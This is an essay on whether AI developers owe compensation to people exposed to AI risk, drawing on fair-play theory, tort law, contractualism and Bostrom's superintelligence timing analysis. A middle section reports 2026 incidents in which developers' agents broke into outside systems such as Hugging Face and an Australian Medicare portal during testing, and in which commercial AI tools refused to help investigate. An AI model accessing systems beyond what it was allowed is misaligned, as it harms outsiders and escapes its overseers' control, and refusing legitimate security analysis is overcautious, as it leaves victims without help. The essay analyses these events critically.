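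Simmons agrees about the books and the music but thinks a narrower form of the principle holds. Rawls had said that the duty falls on people who accept a scheme's benefits, and Nozick's listener has only received them. Simmons imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer. The man benefits without accepting anything. Simmons also imagines Jones, who votes against digging a neighbourhood well and refuses to help pay for it, then takes water from it every night. Jones never consented to the scheme, but he owes his share because he has accepted its benefits. For Simmons, accepting a benefit means either trying to get it and succeeding, or taking it willingly and knowingly.

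Even people who accept a benefit don't owe an unlimited amount. Simmons suggests that a fair share of the burden is proportional to the benefit, so somebody who barely enjoyed the music might owe an hour of broadcasting and an enthusiast a day and a half. Suppose AI did $10 billion of damage a year in the United States, and users shared that cost in proportion to the $172 billion a year they gained. Each would owe about 5.8 cents per dollar gained, so the bookkeeper, who gains $137, would owe $8. If she bears her own $6,000 loss, she pays about 750 times her fair share.

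AI is also probably not a joint scheme of the kind Hart had in mind. The man who kept watering his lawn wronged the other villagers because they had given up watering theirs. Developers and their customers have mostly acted for their own reasons, and haven't given anything up so that the plumber could have cheaper bread. The people AI has harmed have a better claim to have made a sacrifice for the scheme.

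Simmons's narrow version is controversial, because people seem to owe something for benefits they can't refuse, such as national defense. In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) treats military service in a well-defended country as a standard case of a fair-play duty, though nobody there accepts defense the way Jones accepts water. If AI became as necessary as national defense, the plumber might owe something for it too.

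But Klosko's version has conditions that developers would struggle to meet. In one example, Clara's neighbours spend a weekend trimming the trees, which she likes, and then demand that she paint the firehouse red. Klosko thinks the demand can be unfair even if she gains more from the trimmed trees than she loses by painting, because the neighbours chose her task without consulting her. In large schemes, he wants democratic procedures to decide who bears which burdens. A developer that decides on its own how much danger the public should run acts like Clara's neighbours, even if the public gains overall.

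### Which benefits of AI can a person refuse?

Simmons distinguishes "readily available" benefits, which people can easily avoid, from "open" ones, which they can avoid only by changing how they live. A police patrol is an open benefit to everyone in the area, while a special guard on your house is readily available if you ask for it. AI has benefits of both kinds, and several that are hard to classify.

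| Benefit | Can a person refuse it? | Accepted or only received? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot account | easily | accepted |
| An AI tool that an employer requires | only by changing jobs | unclear |
| A drug that AI helped to design | yes, by declining the treatment | accepted, perhaps without knowing AI's part in it |
| Lower prices from firms that use AI | hardly, since shoppers can't tell which prices AI has lowered | received |
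| Faster economic growth | only by emigrating, and perhaps not even then | received |

The benefits most likely to reach non-users are the ones they can't refuse. On Simmons's account, people accept such "open" benefits only if they know that the benefits come from the scheme and think them worth what they must give in return. The Indian farmers who got monsoon forecasts by text message were probably glad of them, but many would not have known that AI helped produce them, and few shoppers could say whether AI made their bread cheaper.

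Many people object to free riding more strongly than Simmons thinks is justified. He describes Willie, who loves his tidy neighbourhood but would rather live in an ugly one than spend his weekends gardening. His neighbours call him a free rider. Simmons replies that Willie owes no more than Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood all day and enjoys the same view, but whom nobody would ask to pull up weeds. Anyone who still thinks Willie owes something could say the same of the plumber, but the plumber's gain is very small, so the debt would again be small too.

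Refusing the benefits of AI also does little to reduce the risk. People can avoid the risk of dying as an airline passenger by not flying, but a person who closes her chatbot account gives up a benefit worth perhaps $11 a month and still faces the same chance of a catastrophe. A chatbot can also still give other people false information about her. She would face the wider risks of AI either way, so even using a chatbot is weak evidence that she accepts them.

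### Bystanders in accident law

American accident law also treats people who seek out a danger differently from bystanders. Under § 24(a) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, people can't rely on strict liability if they were injured because they approached a dangerous activity or animal to get some benefit from it. A vet who takes in a dog known to bite, for example, has to show that the owner was careless. By contrast, the Restatement explains in a passage reprinted by Open Casebook that blasting causes harm with essentially no contribution from the victim.

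The rule depends on why the person came near the danger. The neighbour with the broken arm keeps his claim even if the new flats are good for the town and his sister plans to buy one. He might lose it if he had walked onto the site to collect free stone. Courts haven't yet applied strict liability to AI. If they did, a woman who gave an AI agent her passwords to manage her accounts might be in the vet's position when it deleted her files, while the plumber would be in the neighbour's.

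In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a nearly new car went out of control, apparently because part of it had come loose, and hit an oncoming car, killing one of the people in it. California already made manufacturers strictly liable to buyers and users for defects. The state's Supreme Court extended that protection to bystanders and said that, if anything, they deserved more of it, because buyers can inspect a car and choose a maker with a good reputation, while bystanders have no say in which cars they encounter.

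The victims in *Elmore* were motorists, so they had gained a good deal from cars in general, but the court didn't treat that as a reason to deny them compensation. However, the case is of limited use against AI developers because the victims still had to show that the car was defective, and a chatbot may not count as a product.

### Outsiders whose computers AI agents entered in 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had got into other organisations' computers. Most known cases happened while developers were testing or training new models, so the people harmed weren't using the product at the time.

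The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked it for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. Hugging Face may also have been an OpenAI customer, but the test was unrelated to anything it might have bought.

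Hugging Face had to do much of the investigation itself. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs) reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they couldn't tell an investigator from a criminal, so the company used an open Chinese model to review more than 17,000 actions. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power so researchers could build better defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). In early August, Delangue told CNN that the talks were good, but that his company didn't have the resources for a long court fight with a large developer and didn't want one (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*,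 2026).

Even if OpenAI had agreed, the computing power would have gone to researchers in general. That would have partly met the exposure claim, but it wouldn't have compensated Hugging Face for its own costs.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending entered a government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But everyone enrolled in Medicare depends on the agency that runs the website, including people who have never used an OpenAI product.

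OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion angered the government more than the damage did. According to emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the intrusion happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, at an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw the email the next afternoon. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament in October and described new security measures. No payment from OpenAI to Australia has been made public.

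Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that Meta has found similar behaviour by its own systems, but does not name the organisations or mention payment.

Neither of the two lawsuits that followed over OpenAI's agents would obviously compensate the organisations the agents entered. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, wants a court to bar OpenAI from entering computers without permission but asks for no damages, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Hugging Face isn't a party to the case, which OpenAI calls "completely without merit". The group relies partly on a Californian law that bars companies from arguing in their defence that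 their AI caused the harm on its own. California sued in November, seeking a court order and civil penalties, which would go to the government.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told NPR that California was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state's allegations, including that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, have not yet gone to trial.

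In its complaint, California accepts that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and benefit consumers. But it argues that governments, businesses and members of the public "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost" of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. California therefore rejects the public-benefit objection, though only for badly supervised testing. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the non-profit making a similar charge, that OpenAI insists on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making".

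The objector could correctly answer that testing models for dangerous abilities helps everyone, including outsiders, because it shows developers what they need to fix. But a properly sealed test would have given the public the same benefit. OpenAI was like the driver in Porat and Posner's example who takes the busy road when a quiet one is available.

The 2026 incidents show that people cannot opt out of the risk by avoiding AI products, since anyone who relies on a bank or hospital relies on computers that an agent could enter. The incidents are weaker evidence about the size of the harm, because Australians had already suffered much worse breaches by ordinary criminals. One at the insurer Medibank in 2022 exposed the data of about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

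### People in other countries

An American who doesn't use AI has some say over the companies that build it. She can vote for a senator who wants to make them liable or, if she lives in California, for the attorney general who sues them. An Australian can do neither, although one of the systems OpenAI's agents entered belonged to her government. California would keep any penalties it wins.

Fair play is a particularly weak argument against foreigners. Simmons rejects any account of political duty that binds people to do their part in another country's political enterprise. American politicians may decide that leading the world in AI is worth some danger to Americans, but that doesn't create a duty for a herder in Chad. Klosko's version of the argument wouldn't help either, because foreigners have no part in the democratic procedure that would make the burdens fair.

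Some foreigners can't buy the products. In 2025, for instance, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its chatbot in mainland China. A worker in Shanghai could use Chinese chatbots instead, but a pandemic engineered with an American model's help could still reach him.

Foreigners can sue, but it is hard. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* counts more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, in February 2026. But Canadians live next door, in a rich country with a similar legal system. An American court may send other foreigners home to sue. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the estates of Scottish passengers killed in a plane crash in Scotland sued the American manufacturer in the United States because the law there was more favourable to them. The Supreme Court allowed the case to be dismissed so that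 they could sue in Scotland, and held that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local person's.

A victim who sues at home may win a judgment against a company that has no property there. She then has to ask an American court to enforce it, which takes more time and more lawyers. For a loss of $6,000, that would rarely be worth the cost.

Defenders of developers can answer, with some force, that foreigners have governments that can regulate AI products, tax them or keep them out. The European Union can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with annual sales of $40 billion. Australia's government plans an AI safety law in 2027, and its inquiry into the Medicare breach was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian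 Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

But governments mostly control products that companies sell in their territory, and much of the risk doesn't come from those products. The agent that entered the Medicare website was an internal one that OpenAI hadn't released. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Governments also can't respond to incidents they don't know about, and Reuters notes that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

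Banning foreign AI products can leave a country's people worse off. Suppose each person gains $20 a year from the products and faces an expected loss of $5 from foreign AI, of which only $1 comes from use inside the country. Without a ban, each person is $15 ahead. With a ban, each person loses the $20 gain but still faces the other $4 of expected loss, because the developers continue to impose most of the risk from abroad. The ban therefore leaves each person $19 worse off.

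Taxes work better, but only where people spend enough on AI to tax. If 100,000 people in a country of ten million pay $20 a month for a chatbot, a 5 per cent tax raises $1.2 million a year, or 12 cents a person. The US government may also object to foreign rules for American technology companies, as it did when Australia banned children under 16 from social media. So this answer works fairly well for the European Union, less well for Australia, and is close to useless for a small poor country. It also suits harms from local use, such as false stories in the local language, better than a catastrophe that starts abroad.

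### Cars, aircraft and power stations

The reply from involuntary exposure may apply too widely, because if lack of consent were enough to create an exposure claim, almost every useful activity would create one. People face risks from cars, aircraft and power stations without having chosen them. Cars kill about 7,000 American pedestrians a year, or roughly one person in 50,000, and some of the dead never learned to drive. Yet few people think that carmakers need every pedestrian's consent or owe each one a yearly payment.

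That is a good argument against resting the exposure claim on consent alone, but it weakens the compensation claim much less. Most American states require drivers to carry insurance for the people they injure, and householders under a flight path can often claim from the plane's owner. Nobody asks pedestrians and householders for their consent, but the law regulates licences and speeds and usually gives victims somebody to claim from. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, took a similar view when he compared AI to a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

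Power stations are a harder case because their victims have usually received no compensation. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023) estimated that soot from American coal plants killed about 460,000 older people between 1999 and 2020, most of whom could never have shown which plant was responsible. The objector can fairly say that society tolerated this unchosen risk because everyone wanted electricity. But governments did force the plants to cut their pollution, though after too long a delay to be a good model for AI, and by 2020 yearly deaths were more than 90 per cent below their early level.

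If the Medicare breach were the worst that AI could do, AI would be an ordinary unchosen risk too, and the plumber would need no claim beyond compensation for his own loss. The case for treating AI differently depends on whether it could also cause a disaster far larger than any car or plane crash, such as an engineered pandemic. People can move away from an airport or a power station, though it may be expensive, but they could not escape a pandemic that way. A bankrupt developer also could not compensate all the victims.

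AI also lacks much of the supervision that makes other risks easier to accept. Under international civil aviation rules, if an American plane crashes in Australia, Australia leads the investigation and American experts can take part. When an American company's agent entered an Australian government website, Australia found out from an email 83 days later. That difference comes from the rules, which governments could change. If developers had to report intrusions within days, give foreign investigators access to their records and carry insurance for outsiders, the plumber's lack of choice would matter little more than it does with aircraft, at least for harms small enough to insure.

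## What if each person exposed can expect to gain more than they risk?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares developing superintelligence to having heart surgery that could kill a patient who will probably die within months without it. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. It might kill us all, but it might also cure disease and ageing. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will die within some decades. He thinks surgery is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because a person can stay alive by refusing to play.

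If Bostrom is right, it is hard to defend the exposure claim that developers owe people something merely for putting them in danger. Few people would complain about being put in danger if it added centuries to their life expectancy. His argument is the expected-gain version of the public-benefit objection, with very large numbers.

### How high a risk could people accept?

Bostrom starts with somebody who has 40 years left to live, roughly the world average. If superintelligence learned to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he estimates that about 0.07 per cent of people would die each year, so life expectancy would be about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching the system kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

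(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. Bostrom also gives a modest case, in which success adds only 20 years. The person would then have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

He doesn't claim that anyone should accept a 97 per cent risk, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He counts only people already alive, so his analysis treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now living. He leaves future generations for later work, along with matters he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status. He also leaves out who would profit from superintelligence, which is what the benefit-burden principle is about.

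The 97 per cent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the thirty-first century as highly as next year. In his more detailed models, Bostrom usually discounts future years by 3 per cent a year. With that discount, a life with a yearly death rate of m is worth 1/(m + 0.03) years, which is 18.2 for people today, whose rate is 0.025, and 32.6 after success. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, the discount lowers the limit from 97 per cent to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 per cent. If life after success were also twice as good, as Bostrom assumes in some models, the limit would be 72 per cent.

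Bostrom also accounts for people's caution, since few would toss a coin that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. In the modest case, the degree of caution he assumes would lower the limit from 33 to about 26 per cent, which is still a very high risk.

### The child and the person who never gets the treatment

The 33 per cent limit applies to an average person. The figures below follow from Bostrom's formula, though he does not calculate them himself. The last column assumes that only one person in four gets the treatment if the project succeeds. A person with 40 years left then has a three-in-four chance of living 40 more years and a one-in-four chance of living 60, which averages 45, so the limit is 1 − 40/45.

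| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk if success brings 1,400 years | If it adds 20 years | If it adds 20 years for one person in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 67% | 33% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% | 11% |
| 75 | 95% | 21% | 6% |

Suppose the risk of death is 30 per cent and success adds 20 years for everyone. A woman with ten years left gains 11 years on average, and a man with 40 years left gains two. A small child with 75 years left loses eight and a half. Together the three gain four and a half years, so a calculation based on averages would favour launching, but the child would be made to take a bad bet for the benefit of the other two.

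Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict here. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait, and that giving extra weight to the worst off is therefore a reason to hurry. For the poor, this argument holds only if new treatments reach them. The World Health Organization estimated that at the end of 2003, seven years after drug combinations made HIV treatable in rich countries, about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, roughly 2 per cent of those who needed them. Most Africans with HIV now get the drugs, but millions died before the drugs reached them.

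A very large gain makes up for poor access up to a point. If success gave one person in four 1,400 years of life, the limit on acceptable risk for someone with 40 years left would still be 89 per cent. If it gave one person in a hundred the same gain, the limit would be 25 per cent. For a person certain to get nothing, the limit is zero, however much everyone else gains.

The median American user gains about $137 a year from today's AI, which could justify only a very small risk of death. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules, so $137 makes up for a yearly risk of dying of about one in 95,000. If AI brought a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone within twenty years, the yearly risk would be one in 2,000 and the expected cost to each person about $6,500 a year. Even allowing for heavier use and unmeasured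 indirect gains, anyone who thinks the risk is as high as 1 per cent and claims that ordinary people gain more than they risk has to rely on benefits that don't exist yet.

### Compared with never, or compared with launching later?

Besides having surgery today or refusing it, the patient could wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom accepts this, and most of his paper is about when to launch. Waiting makes a launch safer if safety research lowers the risk every year, but some people alive now will die in the meantime.

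Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and falls each year by a twentieth of its level. Launching today gives each person 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 years on average. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best date is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is today's risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success. With r at 0.051, the answer is just under nine years. By then the risk has fallen to 32 per cent, and a person alive today can expect 774 years. Waiting for half a century would bring the risk below 4 per cent, but fewer than a third of the people alive today would still be there to benefit.

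In this example, a developer that launched today could truthfully say that it had raised everyone's life expectancy from 40 years to 700. But it would also have lowered each person's life expectancy by 74 years compared with waiting. The expected-gain objection works only if launching should be compared with never launching, which is usually the wrong comparison for a company choosing its release date. The developer that released a chatbot a month early without a filter made the same mistake when it wanted credit for everything its users gained.

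Developers can reply that they don't control the date. If a rival will launch in six months, a company that waits nine years achieves nothing. Bostrom thinks the leading developer's advantage is a few months at most, and he lists many ways an imposed pause could backfire, such as work moving to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban becoming permanent. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before using it fully. Competition may well excuse one company for not waiting alone. But if every company gives the same excuse, together they still impose the extra risk, and the people exposed to it have gained nothing from the rush.

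### Killing 97 people to help three

A commenter in an online discussion of the paper focused on one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows x to stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. If 100 people have 40 years left each, they have 4,000 years in all. By the simple formula, a procedure that kills 97 of them and gives the other three 1,400 years each is an improvement, because the total rises to 4,200.

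The commenter expects almost everyone to find the killing horrible, but adds that it is a better deal than Bostrom's gamble for anybody who cares at all about future generations. The surviving 3 per cent of humanity could have children, whereas the gamble leaves a 97 per cent chance that nobody does. So a person who rejects the killing should also reject the gamble.

Bostrom answered that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. The commenter thought the later models had the same problem, since launching is sometimes the best choice in them at a risk of around 32 per cent, as in the example above. Bostrom also thought there could be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology continue, even if the numbers were the same. And a lottery gives everyone the same chance but produces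 very unequal outcomes, which some people think are unfair in themselves.

That last answer is strong when the only possible outcomes are that everyone lives or everyone dies, because then no survivor profits from another person's death. It is much weaker for smaller disasters. If an engineered pandemic killed a tenth of the world and the rest went on to enjoy better medicine, the outcome would be just as unequal as the one Bostrom objects to. He thinks it far from certain that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so he can't dismiss this case as minor. The difference between killing people and letting technology continue is a better defense for a government that declines to stop AI than for the companies that build it.

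### A patient can refuse

Another commenter objected that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes. In the analogy, a planner decides when to operate by adding up years of healthy life. But real people also want their children to be happy, or want to live in a world they understand, and some don't want to live for centuries.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, makes the same complaint more angrily, writing that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He guesses that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would wonder about the sanity of anyone who asked. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anybody builds superintelligence, but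 he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom says he is only exploring one moral view, which Häggström thinks works as a "deniability clause" because politicians and AI executives may treat the results as advice.

Bostrom agrees that his calculations leave out some of what people want. He says caring about one's children is a reason to launch later and caring about one's parents is a reason to launch sooner, so the two may roughly cancel. He told critics that he would not endorse the narrow view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out by itself. He added that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might be born thousands of years from now, and not much to people in other countries.

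These are reasonable defences of writing the paper, but they don't change the fact that the people exposed haven't consented. A surgeon who operates on a patient against his will has wronged him, even if the operation was a good idea. The comparison with surgery also counts against developers after something has gone wrong, because a patient who agreed to heart surgery when the odds were good can still sue if the surgeon leaves a swab in his chest.

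Häggström's majority vote would exclude children, even when they stand to lose. With a 30 per cent risk and a gain of 20 years, a voter with 40 years left might vote yes, while the child could expect to lose eight and a half years. It is harder to say when it is fair to impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, and whether an expected gain for them is enough.

### Could anyone reasonably object?

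Contractualist philosophers, following T.M. Scanlon, think an act is wrong if any set of rules allowing it would give somebody a reasonable objection. Each person can object only on their own behalf. It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of them has as strong an objection as he does.

Ex ante contractualism, one branch of this theory, gives the expected-gain objection its best philosophical support. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is a leading statement of the view, which holds that objections depend on each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Frick discusses mass vaccination, and a simplified example shows the view's appeal. Suppose a disease will kill every child in a country, and a vaccine will save 999 out of 1,000 but kill the other one through its side effects. Each child's chance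 of surviving rises from zero to 99.9 per cent, so no child has a reason to object beforehand, although the vaccine will certainly kill some of them. Bostrom's surgery example has the same structure, with superintelligence in place of the vaccine and old age in place of the disease.

The theory gives this support only if each person's prospects improve. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) examines a case, taken from earlier writers, in which they don't. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Over a lifetime he has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris from a plane. Ten million people are in the same position, so about ten of them will be hit. One day a piece of debris hits Jeb, and he loses his left arm.

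Ex ante contractualism still allows air travel, because a one-in-a-million risk is a much smaller burden than never being able to fly. But Endörfer shows that, under the same theory, Jeb can object to air travel without compensation. If compensation is affordable, it improves his prospects and travellers can still fly. So even under the theory most favourable to developers, people who bear the risk and get none of the benefit can insist on compensation as a condition of being exposed to it.

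Endörfer compares two ways to compensate people under the flight path, paying $500,000 to each person who is hit or paying everyone 50 cents in advance. About 10 of the 10 million people will be hit, so either would cost about $5 million. Someone who cares only about averages would value the two equally and prefer a dollar in advance to either. Ex ante contractualists therefore have no objection to giving Jeb a dollar in advance and nothing more after he loses his arm, which Endörfer calls callous.

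He considers several replies, including that strangers would still have a duty to help Jeb. If that duty covers only a lift to the hospital, that is still callous, since the compensation would have been easy to pay. But if it covers help worth $500,000, the rival theory, ex post contractualism, would also allow air travel. That theory judges a risk from the position of the people the risk will foreseeably injure, and its critics reject it mainly because it seems to forbid nearly everything.

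Another reply is that sensible people are cautious and would prefer the insurance to the dollar. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the victims would cost $5 million. Endörfer doesn't think this settles the matter for contractualists, because each of the many people who share the cost might pay only a little. For anyone who doesn't accept the contractualist rule against adding up small burdens, compensating the victims is clearly better because it costs far less in total.

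A developer that relies on expected gain is offering something like Jeb's dollar. Suppose a person's use of AI is worth $600 to her and carries a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $5 million, so she is $100 ahead on average. If she then loses the $5 million, the developer can correctly say that the bet was a good one for her, but she still has only $600 worth of AI to set against the loss. Her expected gain may justify exposing her to the risk, but it does very little to justify leaving her uncompensated.

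Other philosophers doubt that either theory can stand alone. James (2012) describes a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. If people may object based on actual outcomes, most public policy is hard to justify, but if they may object based only on expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) finds that ex ante contractualism fits our judgments about many public health cases but may not provide a whole ethics of risk.

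The two theories disagree less about extinction than about ordinary harm. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if it will almost certainly happen to somebody. False stories about real people clearly meet that standard, but a 5 per cent risk of extinction doesn't, because there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody dies. He says even ex post contractualists might discount such a harm by how unlikely it is. They may then have to accept Bostrom's gamble if every person really can expect to gain, but they still have strong grounds for requiring compensation for the foreseeable harms along the way.

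### Hansson's test

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who specialises in risk, starts instead from the exposed person's rights. He thinks everyone has a right, though not an absolute one, not to be put at risk by others. Others may override it only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this condition. A cyclist faces danger from lorries, but she also eats food that lorries deliver, and the same rules about speed and insurance protect her.

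The expected-gain objection addresses only half of this test. If the exposed person can expect to gain more than she risks, the risk works to her advantage. But Hansson also asks whether the system is fair, and an arrangement can benefit her and still be very unfair. Suppose a man takes $10,000 from his neighbour's savings without asking, makes $50,000 with it at some risk, and returns $10,100. The neighbour is better off, but most people would think he deserved more than $100, because his money was at risk. Similarly, English and American courts make a trustee who secretly invests trust money for his own benefit hand over the profits, even if the trust lost nothing.

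A developer isn't a trustee, and being exposed to danger isn't the same as lending money. One could also say that people aren't entitled to a share of what others make merely because it endangers them, just as pedestrians aren't entitled to part of the car industry. But traffic laws protect pedestrians, and drivers usually have insurance. Hansson's test doesn't give an exposed person a further claim to cash if she already has decent protection and a real share in the benefits. Many Americans who use AI every day may be in that position for small risks. The plumber who doesn't use it is in a worse position, and a herder in Chad whom an engineered pandemic could kill has neither the protection nor the share.

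Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that people hardly ever know exact probabilities outside games with dice and coins, and that the chance that the experts are wrong can be the largest part of the risk for everyone else. In his example, a man has checked a revolver carefully and is sure it is empty, but he can still sensibly refuse to let somebody point it at his head and pull the trigger.

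Bostrom's formula needs a value for x, and nobody can measure it. If only one in four people gets the modest 20-year treatment, launching benefits the average person only when x is below 11 per cent, so it would at 5 per cent but not at 20. The companies that know most about their systems also stand to gain most from a low estimate, so a fair system of risk-taking would not leave the estimate to them.

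### The girl in Azerbaijan

Ten years before his surgery paper, Bostrom and two colleagues reached a conclusion that supports the exposure claim. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the danger if somebody built a superintelligence, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. They call this goal "universal benefit" and extend it to everyone who is alive at the time or whom the change could harm.

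They also suggest a broader Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider arranging payment for exposure to risk itself. They say this matters most when nobody could pay in full after the harm, which is Weil's worry about the worst AI disasters. But they warn in a footnote that charging innovators for the harm they do to others while ignoring the good they do could produce worse incentives than counting neither. This is close to Ramakrishnan's worry about benefits that developers can't charge for.

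If the girl has 65 years left and the risk is 1 per cent, she loses about eight months of life on average. To break even, she would need about eight months of extra life, or something she values as much, in the 99 cases out of 100 that go well. At a 10 per cent risk, she would need a little over seven years. These are minimum figures, since they leave her no better off than if nobody had built the system, while other people become very rich. Bostrom and his colleagues don't specify an amount. They refer to a "commensurate portion" in one place and "some share" in another, which could be very different sums.

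The cost of sharing might be small compared with the gains. By one estimate, if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its current size, 5 per cent of output would give everyone on earth $40,000 a year. If growth is much slower, the same payment would be far harder to afford, but the developers' argument that everyone stands to gain enormously would also be weaker.

The 2016 argument and the 2026 calculation are more compatible than they seem. Under Bostrom's formula, the girl gains on average only if success brings her the treatment. The 1,400-year figure depends on that assumption, and universal benefit requires roughly the same thing. If the treatment never reaches her village, she bears the risk and gains nothing. So a developer can't use the formula to show that she has no claim to a share, because without the share she loses on average. For people like her, the expected gain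 can justify imposing the risk only if the benefits are shared.

The condition also has to be met in advance, at least in part. A vague promise of a share is worth less to the girl, just as a one-in-four chance of treatment lowered the acceptable risk in the table from 33 to 11 per cent. A developer that wanted to rely on her expected gain would need to make the promise binding before exposing her to the risk, whether through a treaty, a tax or some scheme for distributing windfall profits, because she couldn't enforce a promise made only in a press release.

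## What have courts and legislatures done when a dangerous activity served the public?

Only a court or a legislature could give the girl in Azerbaijan a promise she could enforce, and both have dealt with the public-benefit objection many times. Drug makers, railways and power companies raised it before AI developers did. When a judge or a legislature agrees that an activity is useful, the injured person may lose her claim, the business may have to pay her, or someone else may pay her.

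### Washbasins, tanneries and water pipes

Somebody blocked the waste pipe of a washbasin in a Melbourne building and left the tap running, and the water ruined a tenant's stock on a lower floor. The tenant sued the man who controlled the building, relying on *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case about a reservoir, so that he didn't have to prove carelessness. In 1913 the Privy Council, a London court that heard appeals from the British Empire, decided against him. According to Casemine's summary of the decision, *Rickards v Lothian*, the judges treated ordinary household plumbing as a "natural" use of land, to which the *Rylands* rule does not apply. They added that an occupier need not pay for damage that a malicious stranger causes alone.

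Lord Moulton, who gave the judges' reasons, defined the rule more narrowly than a case about a washbasin required. He said it covered only special uses of land that bring extra danger, not ordinary uses or "such a use as is proper for the general benefit of the community". Owners of gasworks and arms factories could then argue that the rule did not cover them because the public needed them. In *Read v. Lyons* (1946), an inspector injured by an explosion at a wartime munitions factory lost her claim in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The main reason was that nothing had escaped from the factory's land, but some of the judges also doubted that making munitions there was a non-natural use.

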